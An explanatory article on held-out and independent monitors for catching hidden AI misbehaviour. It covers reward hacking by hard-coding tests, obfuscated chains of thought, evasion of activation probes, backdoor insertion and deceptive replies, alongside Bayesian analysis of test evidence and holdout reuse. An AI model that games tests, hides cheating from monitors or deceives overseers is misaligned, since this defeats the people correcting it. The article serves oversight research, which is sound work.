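# Held-out and independent monitors for detecting hidden misbehaviour in AI systems

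## What a held-out monitor is and why misbehaviour can escape the monitor used in training

In AI safety, a monitor is a detector that scores what an AI model does for signs of misbehaviour. It may read the model's answers, its actions, its written reasoning, or the numbers it computes internally. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, notes in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, third parties and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

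A trained-against monitor is one whose score enters the reward, so training pushes the model to satisfy the monitor. With a held-out monitor, the developer uses the score only to judge the resulting model, never to change it. A small example shows why a developer who trains against one monitor needs to hold another back.

### A coding model with two possible endings

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write a function that returns the sum of all prime numbers below n. The model makes many attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with high reward become more likely. The developer tests each program on three inputs, 10, 50 and 100, for which the right answers are 17, 328 and 1060. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise.

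One attempt ignores prime numbers and has only three lines, which return 17 for 10, 328 for 50 and 1060 for 100. It earns a reward of 1, and training makes programs like it more common. Programmers call this hard-coding the tests. It is a clear example of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Commercial coding agents do it too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three of them hard programming problems with the test cases in an open file. On well-posed problems, the agents hard-coded answers in at most about 2 per cent of attempts. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers, each agent did so two to four times.

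The model in the example also writes a chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Just before the three-line program, that text contains the words "let's hack" and a plan to copy the expected answers. Real models can be this explicit, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the same phrase as typical of what its researchers found. So the developer sets up a second language model to read the chain of thought and flag any plan to cheat, much as OpenAI did with a simple prompt to GPT-4o. Each flag takes 1 point off the reward.

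A cheat that the model reveals in its reasoning now earns 1 − 1 = 0. A correct program earns 1, and so does a cheat when the reasoning contains nothing to flag. Since these two earn the same reward, which one training favours depends on how easily the model finds each. If the model can solve the problem on only a third of its attempts, honest work earns a third of a point on average, while cheating silently earns a full point.

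After enough training, the monitor stops flagging the model's chain of thought. The model may have learned to write a loop that finds the primes and adds them up. Or it may write in its chain of thought that the function should be quick for the inputs in question, and still submit a program that returns the hard-coded answers 17, 328 and 1060. Both programs pass the tests and neither chain of thought triggers the monitor, so the developer can't tell from these results which outcome occurred. The second outcome is called obfuscation, in which misbehaviour continues under training in a form that looks harmless to the monitor. OpenAI got a mixture of the two when it penalised a model's reasoning in this way. The model cheated less overall, but the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained.

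*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, gives the general reason. Training against a measure produces behaviour that looks good by that measure, so even a misaligned model will probably pass, and passing is little evidence that the model is aligned. In the example, testing n = 20 would tell the two programs apart, because the honest program returns 77 and the three-line program has no answer. That input works as a very simple held-out monitor as long as the developer keeps it out of the reward.

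### Errors, and what training does with them

Most monitors produce a score and flag anything that scores above a threshold. A false positive is a flag on honest work, and a false negative is misbehaviour that gets no flag. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but also produces more false positives. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random example of misbehaviour above a random example of honest work. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

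Hidden tests can miss cheating and can also fail honest programs. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten test cases per problem, and three times Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed them all with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. Some honest programs failed a hidden test because they were slow or overlooked an unusual input. A language model was a better judge. On the well-posed problems, GPT-5 caught every confirmed case of cheating and raised one false alarm. But there were only 12 confirmed cases, and apart from spot checks the human reviewers looked mainly at programs that some detector had flagged, so a cheat that every detector missed would have been recorded as honest.

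A monitor can also have a high false-negative rate when nobody has trained against it, so holding one out of training does not make it reliable. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models on rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, such as passing some tests but not all, and did not grade their reasoning. Their chain-of-thought monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the hacking attempts on average.

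Training a model against a monitor rewards misbehaviour that the monitor misses, which makes false negatives more common. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. They penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged its answer. The monitor in each run was either a larger language model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Most runs still ended in reward hacking.

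The same researchers built artificial monitors by taking the true labels and flipping 10 or 30 per cent of them at random. These suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors, even though the real ones were no less accurate before training. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the researchers calculated that cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, but the real judge's errors did. Explanations after the code appeared in 5 per cent of hacks without a monitor and 29 per cent with the judge, while print statements with labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 per cent. Each feature correlated very weakly with the judge's mistakes (about −0.03), so the rise in their frequency is better evidence that the model had learned which hacks the judge missed. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's accuracy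 before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work as a penalty.

### How a second monitor can differ from the first

The most obvious difference is in what the monitor reads. Applied to the prime-number example, the main options look like this.

| What the monitor reads | What exposes the cheat | How the cheat can get past |
|---|---|---|
| Output (the finished program) | Three inputs with three answers beside them | Comments that present the list as a lookup table for speed |
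| Actions | A command that opens the test file | The task description already shows the tests |
| Chain of thought | A stated plan to copy the answers | Reasoning that never mentions the plan |
| Activations, through a probe | Internal activity that resembles known cheating | Activity that has shifted, or a cheat unlike the known cases |
| Hidden tests | No correct answer for 20 | A shortcut that happens to cover the hidden inputs |

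Each of these is a partial view of the model, with its own blind spots. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, defines a view's monitorability as how well one can identify particular aspects of a model's actions from it, such as whether they will cause harm. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that reading the reasoning works best against harms that require complex reasoning and misses harms that don't. A model needs hardly any reasoning to copy three numbers, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss it.

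Researchers disagree about how many kinds of monitoring a developer can use in training without losing the ability to detect misbehaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces an exchange about this. Bronson Schoen argues that a developer who trains against behaviour can still turn to the chain of thought, and then to the activations, whereas one who trains directly against activations may get obfuscated activations. Neel Nanda replies that model internals are a large category. If simple linear probes break, non-linear ones may still work, and if probing for one concept fails, probing for another may work. Whether he is right depends on whether these tools all fail together, which has to be tested by experiment.

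Monitors that read the same text can run on different models. Wong and colleagues gave the same prompt to four language models, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. A probe can read either the activations of the model in training or those of a frozen earlier copy that processes the same text. Training cannot alter the frozen copy, so only a change in the text can fool a probe on it, but that probe cannot show what the trained model itself computes.

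The data used to build a monitor also matters. Wong and colleagues built one probe from data on other tasks and another from hacks at the coding task itself, collected from three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs using the second probe as a penalty, hacking never became established. In seven runs that differed mainly in the order of the training problems, hacking also stayed low, but the model learned to shift its internal representations away from what the probe detected.

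Monitors also differ in when they run and who runs them. A developer can score every training attempt, a few saved versions of the model, the finished model, or its work for real users. The training team may run the monitor, or a separate group at the same company, or someone outside it. Some checks also need a physical barrier. In the tasks of *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an AI agent can read one scorer in its workspace and sometimes edit it, while a second evaluator in an isolated container recomputes the result on data the agent cannot reach. Developers can also plant whole tasks, called canary evaluations, whose set-up makes misbehaviour visible.

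### Two kinds of independence

All these differences serve to make the second monitor independent of the first, but people use "independent" for two separate properties.

Two monitors have independent errors if, on the same model at the same moment, a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Researchers can measure this without any training if they run both monitors on known cases of misbehaviour and count the shared misses.

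Two monitors are independent under training if training a model against one leaves the other as accurate as before. Only a training run can show whether they are. The held-out monitor can lose accuracy through evasion or degradation. Suppose that before training it gave hacks an average score of 0.9 and honest programs 0.2, with the threshold at 0.5. If the averages after training are 0.4 and 0.1, the model has evaded the monitor. The old threshold misses most hacks, but a new one at 0.25 would catch many of them. If hacks and honest programs both score around 0.4, the monitor has degraded, and no threshold separates them. AUROC falls under degradation but can stay high under evasion.

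An output monitor and a chain-of-thought monitor can miss very different cases and still both fail under training. In OpenAI's coding tasks, a monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions caught many hacks that an actions-only monitor missed. Yet Drori, Marks, Woodworth and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that training a model against a monitor that sees only its outputs can make its chain of thought look safe too.

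Probes are a likely example of the reverse. Two probes built from the same data by the same recipe will tend to miss the same cases. Suppose a developer freezes one, trains the model against it, and then fits the other to the finished model's activations. If the model escaped the first probe by moving its internal representations, the second can still find them. Nanda expects this to work in most cases. He worries more about updating the training probe every hundred steps or so, which could teach the model to have no easily probed representations at all. His expectation is a judgement, though, and Wong and colleagues found that models first exploited cases the probe already got wrong and shifted their representations only later. A new probe built from the same data could well make the same mistakes.

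Using different monitors does not guarantee that they stay independent when a model is trained against one of them. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against the Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three held-out judges fell by 30 to 34 per cent. These estimates come from three training runs and have wide margins of error. All four judges also shared a prompt, which may account for part of the effect.

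### Leakage

Even a held-out monitor with both kinds of independence can fail through leakage, which occurs when information from that monitor in any way influences the model during training. Leakage comes from the developer's procedure, so it can occur even if the held-out monitor is very different from the training monitor.

A developer may include the held-out monitor's score, or the material it depends on, in the reward by mistake. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes one such possible effect. If the grader penalizes a model only in the rare cases where its reasoning mentions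 misaligned goals, the model could learn to leave them out while its general monitorability score does not change.

Developers can also leak information from the held-out check into training. A developer who discards every training run that fails the check, changes the settings and tries again is selecting models by that check, even though its score never enters a reward. In the prime-number example, a stronger temptation is to add 20 to the tests that earn reward after seeing the program fail on it. The next model may then add a fourth hard-coded line that returns 77, and the developer would need a new hidden input to detect this.

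## What passing a held-out test shows: the probabilities

Selecting models by a held-out test leaks some information into training, but in 2025 Matt MacDermott argued on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that selection is still very different from training against the test. His argument rests on a short calculation. Changing its assumptions one at a time shows how much evidence a pass provides in less favourable cases.

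### One test at the end of training

Suppose a developer picks training recipes at random from a list, and each pick has a 10 per cent chance of producing an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developer intended. The developer has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned models pass. Out of 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so a pass raises the probability of alignment from 10 to 50 per cent.

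Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Here it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds of alignment are 1 to 9 before the test, so after a pass they are 9 to 9, or even. Since 18 per cent of runs pass, the developer needs an average of 1 / 0.18, or about 5.6, runs to get a passing model.

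Suppose the developer instead uses the same test in training and penalises the model for failing it. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that for any misaligned model that fails, there is a misaligned model with almost the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that passes. The penalty will then probably turn a failing model into the similar one that passes, without changing its goals. If this happens every time, all 90 misaligned models pass along with the 10 aligned ones, and a pass leaves the probability that a model is aligned at 10 per cent. MacDermott offers this figure as a likely outcome, because nobody can be sure how a new penalty will alter the path that training takes, whereas the 50 per cent figure follows from the set-up.

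He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first who can do it probably speaks French. Bob uses the same test but puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so the first person to walk past can prepare by getting a chatbot to translate it.

MacDermott's figures are optimistic, and he accepts that the outlook is bleak with worse ones. If only 1 per cent of recipes produce an aligned model and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2 per cent. A pass is therefore weak evidence of alignment, even though nobody has trained against the test.

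### Recipes that fail together

The calculation also assumes that each recipe succeeds or fails independently of the others. A commenter on MacDermott's post disputed this, seeing a fair chance that alignment is easy and many recipes work, and a fair chance that it is hard and almost none do. There is good reason to expect such correlation, because successive training runs at one company may differ in only a few settings, and the people who devise the recipes read one another's work.

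In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every recipe works and a 90 per cent chance that none does. If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50 per cent. If the first model fails and the second passes, the probability that the second is aligned is 10 per cent, the same as before any test, because that sequence is equally likely whether every recipe works (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) or none does (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). After two failures and a pass, the probability is about 1 per cent.

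The table compares this case with MacDermott's and with one in between, where there is a one-in-five chance that half the recipes work and a four-in-five chance that none do. In all three cases, a randomly chosen recipe has a 10 per cent chance of working.

| Run on which a model first passes | Independent recipes | Half work (20%) or none (80%) | All work (10%) or none (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 50% |
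| Second | 50% | 37% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| Any (retry until one passes) | 50% | 18% | 10% |

The bottom row gives the probability for someone who knows that a model passed but not how many failed before it. In the all-or-nothing case, if the developer retries until a model passes, this probability is the same 10 per cent base rate that the developer started with. Some model always passes eventually, whether or not any recipe works, so learning that one passed provides no information.

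Retrying therefore helps only if some recipes work and others don't. In the discussion under the post, one participant granted this but doubted that every recipe would work even if alignment turned out to be easy. That seems right, and it favours the middle column over the right-hand one, but the middle column is still well below 50 per cent by the third run. An outside reviewer who learns that a model passed a held-out test needs to know how many earlier models failed it.

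### Adding another test

Suppose the developer holds out two tests, one that reads outputs and one that reads the chain of thought. Each has the pass rates above, 90 per cent for aligned models and 10 per cent for misaligned ones. If their errors are fully independent, the likelihood ratios multiply. A pass on the output test brings the odds that the model is aligned to 1 to 1, and a pass on the chain-of-thought test brings them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. But more runs fail, because only 9 per cent of models pass both tests, so the developer needs about 11 runs on average to get one that does.

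The reasoning test adds much less evidence if it isn't independent of the output test. Suppose that misaligned models which pass the output test also pass the reasoning test half the time, because whatever hides their misbehaviour from one monitor often hides it from the other. The reasoning test then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and a model that passes both tests has about a 64 per cent probability of being aligned, compared with 90 per cent if the tests were independent.

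MacDermott notes that a few decent independent detectors could work as well as one very good detector. In his weak case, with a base rate of 1 per cent and a likelihood ratio of 2, it would take seven fully independent tests to get past even odds.

The probabilities change if the developer trains against the output test and holds out only the reasoning test. On MacDermott's assumption, every model now passes the output test and 10 per cent are aligned. What a pass on the reasoning test adds depends on how independent the two tests remain under training. If misaligned models still pass the reasoning test only 10 per cent of the time, a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, the same as if there were no output test. If training against outputs has also taught the models to write harmless-looking reasoning, so that half of the misaligned ones pass, the probability drops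 to 17 per cent. If all of them pass, a pass leaves the probability at 10 per cent. These figures all assume that the reasoning test stayed out of the reward, which is not always safe to assume, since OpenAI has accidentally graded chains of thought.

### How repeated use wears out a test

If ten recipes are all bad and each has a 10 per cent chance of producing a model that passes, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35 per cent. The chance that at least one passes is therefore 65 per cent, and with 22 bad recipes it reaches 90 per cent. A pass somewhere on the list is then weak evidence that the list contains a good recipe. This is consistent with MacDermott's 50 per cent, because his list had one good recipe in ten and the good ones accounted for half of the passes.

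The larger problem is that developers learn from the results. MacDermott acknowledges that people who build models usually look at which earlier attempts scored well, try something similar, and aim for the highest score they can get, rather than drawing recipes at random until one clears a threshold. Selecting recipes this way does by hand some of what the training algorithm would do if the test were used in training. Suppose a bad recipe passes because the test contains no task on which its model would misbehave, and the developer then tries variations on it. The test misses the variations' misbehaviour for the same reason, so misaligned models among them might pass 80 per cent of the time instead of 10. The likelihood ratio then falls from 9 to about 1.1, and a pass raises the probability that the model is aligned only from 10 per cent to 11.

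Statisticians call this overfitting to the holdout set. A holdout set is data an analyst sets aside to estimate a finished model's accuracy, and the estimate is sound only if the model does not depend on that data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how inaccurate the estimate can be when it does. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a randomly chosen label. No classifier can predict such labels with more than 50 per cent accuracy.

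Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both the training and holdout sets. It then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. This classifier scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50 per cent. Each check of an attribute had revealed a little about the chance patterns in the holdout data, and the classifier combined those patterns.

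### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a way to reuse a holdout set safely. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout data and gives away as little as it can:

1. The analyst submits a function that scores each example between 0 and 1, such as whether a classifier gets it wrong.
2. Thresholdout averages the scores on the training set and on the holdout set. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
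3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise added, and takes 1 from a fixed budget B. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise gives the method a property called differential privacy, which means that changing any single holdout example barely alters the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore can't learn much from the answers about the quirks of particular examples.

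The guarantee covers m questions, where the analyst may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true average until the analyst has asked B questions on which the training average is off by more than τ/2. The number of holdout examples n that this requires is of the order of

ln(m/β)/τ² × min{ B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) }

The part before the multiplication sign is the amount of data needed to answer m questions fixed in advance, and the rest is the factor by which that amount increases when the analyst can adapt. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, but the budget has to grow more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival method, identifies this as a limit on how many bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle.

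When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 percentage points. They used less cautious settings than the proof requires, so the experiment is evidence that the method works in practice but does not demonstrate the theorem.

Many held-out tests of AI models return only a pass or a fail. Dwork and colleagues have a version for such tests, SparseValidate, which limits both the number of questions and the number of times the rarer answer can come up. The proof relies on counting the possible sequences of results. Suppose a pass is the rarer answer, and at most two of the first ten models have passed. Only 56 sequences are possible (1 with no passes, 10 with one and 45 with two), so the developer can have reacted to the results in at most 56 ways. If a bad model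 chosen in advance would pass by luck 1 time in 10,000, an eleventh model chosen in light of the results does so at most 56 times in 10,000. But if a bad model would pass by luck 10 per cent of the time, the same bound exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing, so a test must be very reliable to begin with if it is to be reused much.

"By luck" here refers to which test cases the holdout happens to contain. The theorem for Thresholdout assumes that these cases are independent random draws from the same source as the cases the developer cares about, and that the analyst sees the holdout only through the algorithm. Under these assumptions, it guarantees that the average on the holdout is close to the average over the whole source. This guarantee does not help with a blind spot in the monitor. If a monitor gives a disguised hack a low suspicion score on every possible task, Thresholdout will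 accurately estimate a misleadingly low average. Nor does the guarantee help if a model behaves differently in real use than on test tasks, because real use is then a different source.

### How bad overfitting is in practice

Machine-learning competitions provide evidence that reusing a test set often doesn't cause the problems that are possible in theory. On Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, contestants submit predictions for a whole test set without knowing how the organisers have divided it. Their scores on one part appear on a public leaderboard throughout the competition, while their scores on the other part stay private until after the deadline. If contestants overfit to the leaderboard, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

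Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), made this comparison for 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the busiest competition scored by accuracy, the two scores matched closely despite over 35,000 submissions. Even among the top tenth of submissions, which should be the most overfitted, the effect of overfitting was typically below 1 percentage point. A finer statistical test often found larger gaps than chance alone would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but too little to change which submissions ranked near the top.

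The same pattern appears in image recognition, where researchers had used the same test sets for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but the models ranked in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the models had heavily overfitted to the old tests, later models would have gained little on the new images. The drop is still a warning that accuracy can fall on new data even when researchers closely follow the original procedure for collecting it.

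Five of the accuracy competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined had unusually large gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. Three others had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples. The last had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 10,000 test examples as protection. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that earlier work on tuning model settings found that performance often fell between validation and final testing, especially with about 1,000 observations or fewer. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder, a leaderboard mechanism designed to resist overfitting, has a flaw that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

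Confirmed cases of misbehaviour are scarce, and Gabor and colleagues had only 12 on their well-posed problems. The seven-person competition also suggests that the raw number of tasks can make a test seem stronger than it is. A thousand test tasks generated from seven templates may protect a developer little better than seven would.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that in these Kaggle competitions, making real progress was easier than overfitting substantially, whereas in the prime-number example, silent cheating was the easier route. A private Kaggle score also compares predictions with the correct answers, while a held-out monitor can be wrong about whether a model misbehaved. The competitions are therefore good evidence that choosing among models with a large, random, accurately labelled test causes little overfitting, but much weaker evidence about choosing with a small set of test tasks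 scored by a fallible monitor.

### Whether the test should be held out at all

MacDermott treats the share of aligned models as fixed, whatever the developer does with the test. A commenter on his post, dil leik og, objected that both approaches change which models training produces, and that the mix produced without the test is nothing special. The training objective may already correlate with the test, and increasing that correlation may be worthwhile.

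A longer reply to MacDermott develops the objection with Bayes' rule. The odds of alignment after a pass are the base odds times the likelihood ratio, and training on a test can change both. MacDermott's example has base odds of 1 to 9 and a likelihood ratio of 9, so a model that passes a held-out test is 50 per cent likely to be aligned. Suppose that training on the test makes every model pass, which reduces the likelihood ratio to 1, but also raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent. A model that passes is then 60 per cent likely to be aligned, so training on the test is better. If training raises the share only to 30 per cent, holding the test out is better. If the likelihood ratio falls only to 3, training on the test is better as long as it raises the share above 25 per cent.

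One reason training on a test might raise the share so much, according to the reply, is that the test may be hard to fake early in training, when the model is weak, and easy later. If a model's values tend to persist once formed, training on the test early could produce good values that last, even though the finished model could fool the same test. The reply compares this to signs of shared culture that are reliable in children and less so in adults.

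If each training run cost 10 billion dollars, as in the reply's example, a company might be willing to discard only a few, and MacDermott's 5.6 runs would cost about 56 billion dollars. A company that can afford only one run has to care most about whether its first model is aligned, and it may end up deploying a model that fails the test.

Training on a bad test can also do harm. The reply's example is a test that rewards a model for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with some small faults will admit them and lose marks, while a misaligned one can pass by admitting nothing. If 60 per cent of aligned models and 90 per cent of misaligned ones pass such a test, a pass lowers the probability that a model is aligned from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

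MacDermott and the reply both accept Bayes' rule. The reply says that a developer who only wants to measure alignment should avoid training on the measure, and MacDermott concedes that ordinary validation, as a search guided by earlier scores, is somewhere between random sampling and training. They disagree about what a penalty does to a misaligned model. MacDermott infers that the penalty will mostly produce disguise, because misaligned models that fail the test are close to ones that pass it. The reply denies that this closeness settles the matter, because the rest of the reward also affects what the model learns. If the rest of the reward is already 10 units higher for the failing version, a penalty of 1 unit changes little. If it is the same for both versions, 1 unit may be enough to produce the disguised one.

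Which of them is right about a given test depends on how much training on it raises the share of aligned models. Once every model passes, the test can't measure that, so the developer needs another measure that training has not affected. The reply's own proposal depends on such a measure. Developers would use trusted tests on throwaway runs to learn which recipes are bad, then use the best recipe in the run that counts. Another contributor to the forum debate proposes that developers train on almost none of the tests, use some to choose between methods, and reserve the best ones to detect whether alignment is failing.

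## Experiments in which a second measure found what the trained monitor missed

To tell an honest model from one that has only become harder to catch, researchers choose a task where cheating is easy to verify or plant the misbehaviour themselves. They then compare what the monitor reports with what the model did.

### A penalty on reasoning, with the actions as a check

The first clear demonstration was the OpenAI experiment mentioned earlier, which Baker and colleagues described in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Penalising the chain of thought reduced cheating but caused the monitor to miss nearly all the cheating that remained. The researchers began with a held-out monitor that read a frontier model's reasoning, actions and final answers during training. It detected cheating much better than a monitor that read only the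 actions.

They then made a monitor's verdict part of the reward. They used coding tasks with one very easy hack, editing the test cases despite an instruction not to. An attempt earned 1 if the tests passed and the monitor found nothing wrong in the chain of thought, and 0 otherwise. The researchers could still count the cheating this monitor missed, because an edited test file shows up in the model's actions whatever the model wrote beforehand.

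The experiment's reward rule may have encouraged concealment, because a cheat that the monitor caught earned 0, the same as an honest attempt that failed. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a hard problem honestly, and each cheat has a 10 per cent chance of going unflagged. Cheating then earns 0.1 on average and honest work earns 0.02. If a caught cheat earned −1 instead, cheating would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model might stop cheating before it learned to conceal it.

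Baker and colleagues also tried leaving the monitor out of training and using it afterwards to reject the answers it flagged. After a moderate amount of training, this seems to have produced more honest solutions than the penalty did, but the advantage did not last in long runs. That makes sense, since a model that cheats on nearly every attempt produces few honest answers to select from.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a comment by Josh Levy on the paper by Baker and colleagues. Levy objects that the penalising monitor read the chain of thought but not the tool calls or code edits. Baker and colleagues chose this restriction to study pressure on the reasoning by itself, and they acknowledge that giving the monitor the full record would be more natural. Levy argues that the restriction made obfuscation the easiest thing to learn, because the model could go on cheating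 through its actions if it kept its intentions out of the text. If the monitor had also seen the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising the hack in both places.

If Levy is right, the result is weak evidence of how often obfuscation would arise for a developer whose monitor reads both the reasoning and the actions. For this hack, such a monitor would probably have caught nearly every case from the edits alone. But other hacks are harder to recognise, and the actions-only monitor missed many of them in the frontier training run. Once a penalty has removed signs of cheating from the reasoning, a monitor that reads both may do no better than one that reads only the actions. Levy's remedy would also make hidden cheating harder to measure. The researchers could count cases that the reasoning didn't reveal because the penalty didn't depend on the actions. If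 the monitor had also read the actions, the researchers would have needed a third measure to know whether a fall in cheating was real.

The same essay summarises *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, an Anthropic experiment that bears on the dispute. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert backdoors (hidden weaknesses) into code without alerting a monitor. The model used its reasoning to devise more sophisticated backdoors when the monitor saw only the finished code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also saw the reasoning. When it faced both monitors at once, it could no longer use reasoning to get more backdoors through without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

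In that experiment, giving one monitor the whole record, as Levy suggests, was not enough. Adding a second monitor that never read the model's arguments helped. The comparison is imperfect, though. Levy argues that honest work may be the easier way to earn the reward, but this model did not have that option because the researchers were training it to commit sabotage.

### Probes as the penalty

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (FAR.AI, 2026) tests a penalty based on activations. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes it, the researchers built a coding environment in which models learn to hard-code test cases without being prompted to cheat. They then trained the models against deception probes built from material outside programming. Hard-coding is visible in the finished program, so the researchers can check for cheating without relying on the probe.

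Some models became honest, and others kept cheating and still set off the probe. The rest cheated but evaded the probe, some through what the researchers call obfuscated activations, in which the model's internal representations shifted until the probe no longer responded. Others used an obfuscated policy, in which the model wrote a justification for the hack into its output.

A developer could in principle distinguish all four by adding a second copy of the probe, which reads the same text through a frozen copy of the original model. These are the readings one would expect:

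| Outcome | Finished program | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Solves the problem | Low | Low |
| Openly deceptive | Hard-coded | High | High |
| Obfuscated activations | Hard-coded | Low | High |
| Obfuscated policy | Hard-coded | Low | Low |

The probe on the trained model gives the same reading whether the model is honest or uses either form of obfuscation. The probe on the frozen copy reveals shifted activations, but a persuasive justification can fool both probes, and then only inspecting the program itself reveals the cheat. This is easy when the cheat is three stored answers, but it would be much harder for a hack that looks like a reasonable design decision.

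The models ended up honest when the detector penalty and the KL penalty were both high enough. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty grows as the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text move away from those it assigned before this stage of training. A plausible explanation for the result is that a large detector penalty removes the gain from cheating that is caught, while a large KL penalty discourages the model from developing unusual ways of writing. The KL penalty measures only text, however, so it restrains changes in the activations less directly. It also makes useful new behaviour harder to learn.

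### How accurate a lie detector has to be

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) measures this trade-off. Cundy and Gleave built a set of about 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one example, an assistant in a smartphone app has notes recording that a fault made it recommend unsuitable material to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave call a reply deceptive only if the earlier context directly contradicts it, which leaves little room for dispute about what is true.

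The experiment simulates a company with two sources of feedback. Cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice it, and expensive reviewers recognise lies and reject them. A lie detector decides which replies go to the reviewers. It is a probe that Cundy and Gleave trained on 5 per cent of the data, for which they supplied the true labels. A lie that escapes the detector is worth 2 points, the truth 1, and a caught lie −1. A standard formula turns these values into simulated preferences:

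P(rater prefers the lie) = e^(value of lie) / (e^(value of lie) + e^(value of truth))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth about 73 per cent of the time. The formula gives 12 per cent for a caught lie, although the paper gives 5 per cent.

Cundy and Gleave used these preferences to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with two methods. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and a second model trained on the raters' preferences scores them. In DPO, the model learns directly from the fixed pairs of replies, without receiving scores for its own replies. GPT-4o served as the independent measure, judging whether the trained model's replies to new prompts were deceptive. It agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time.

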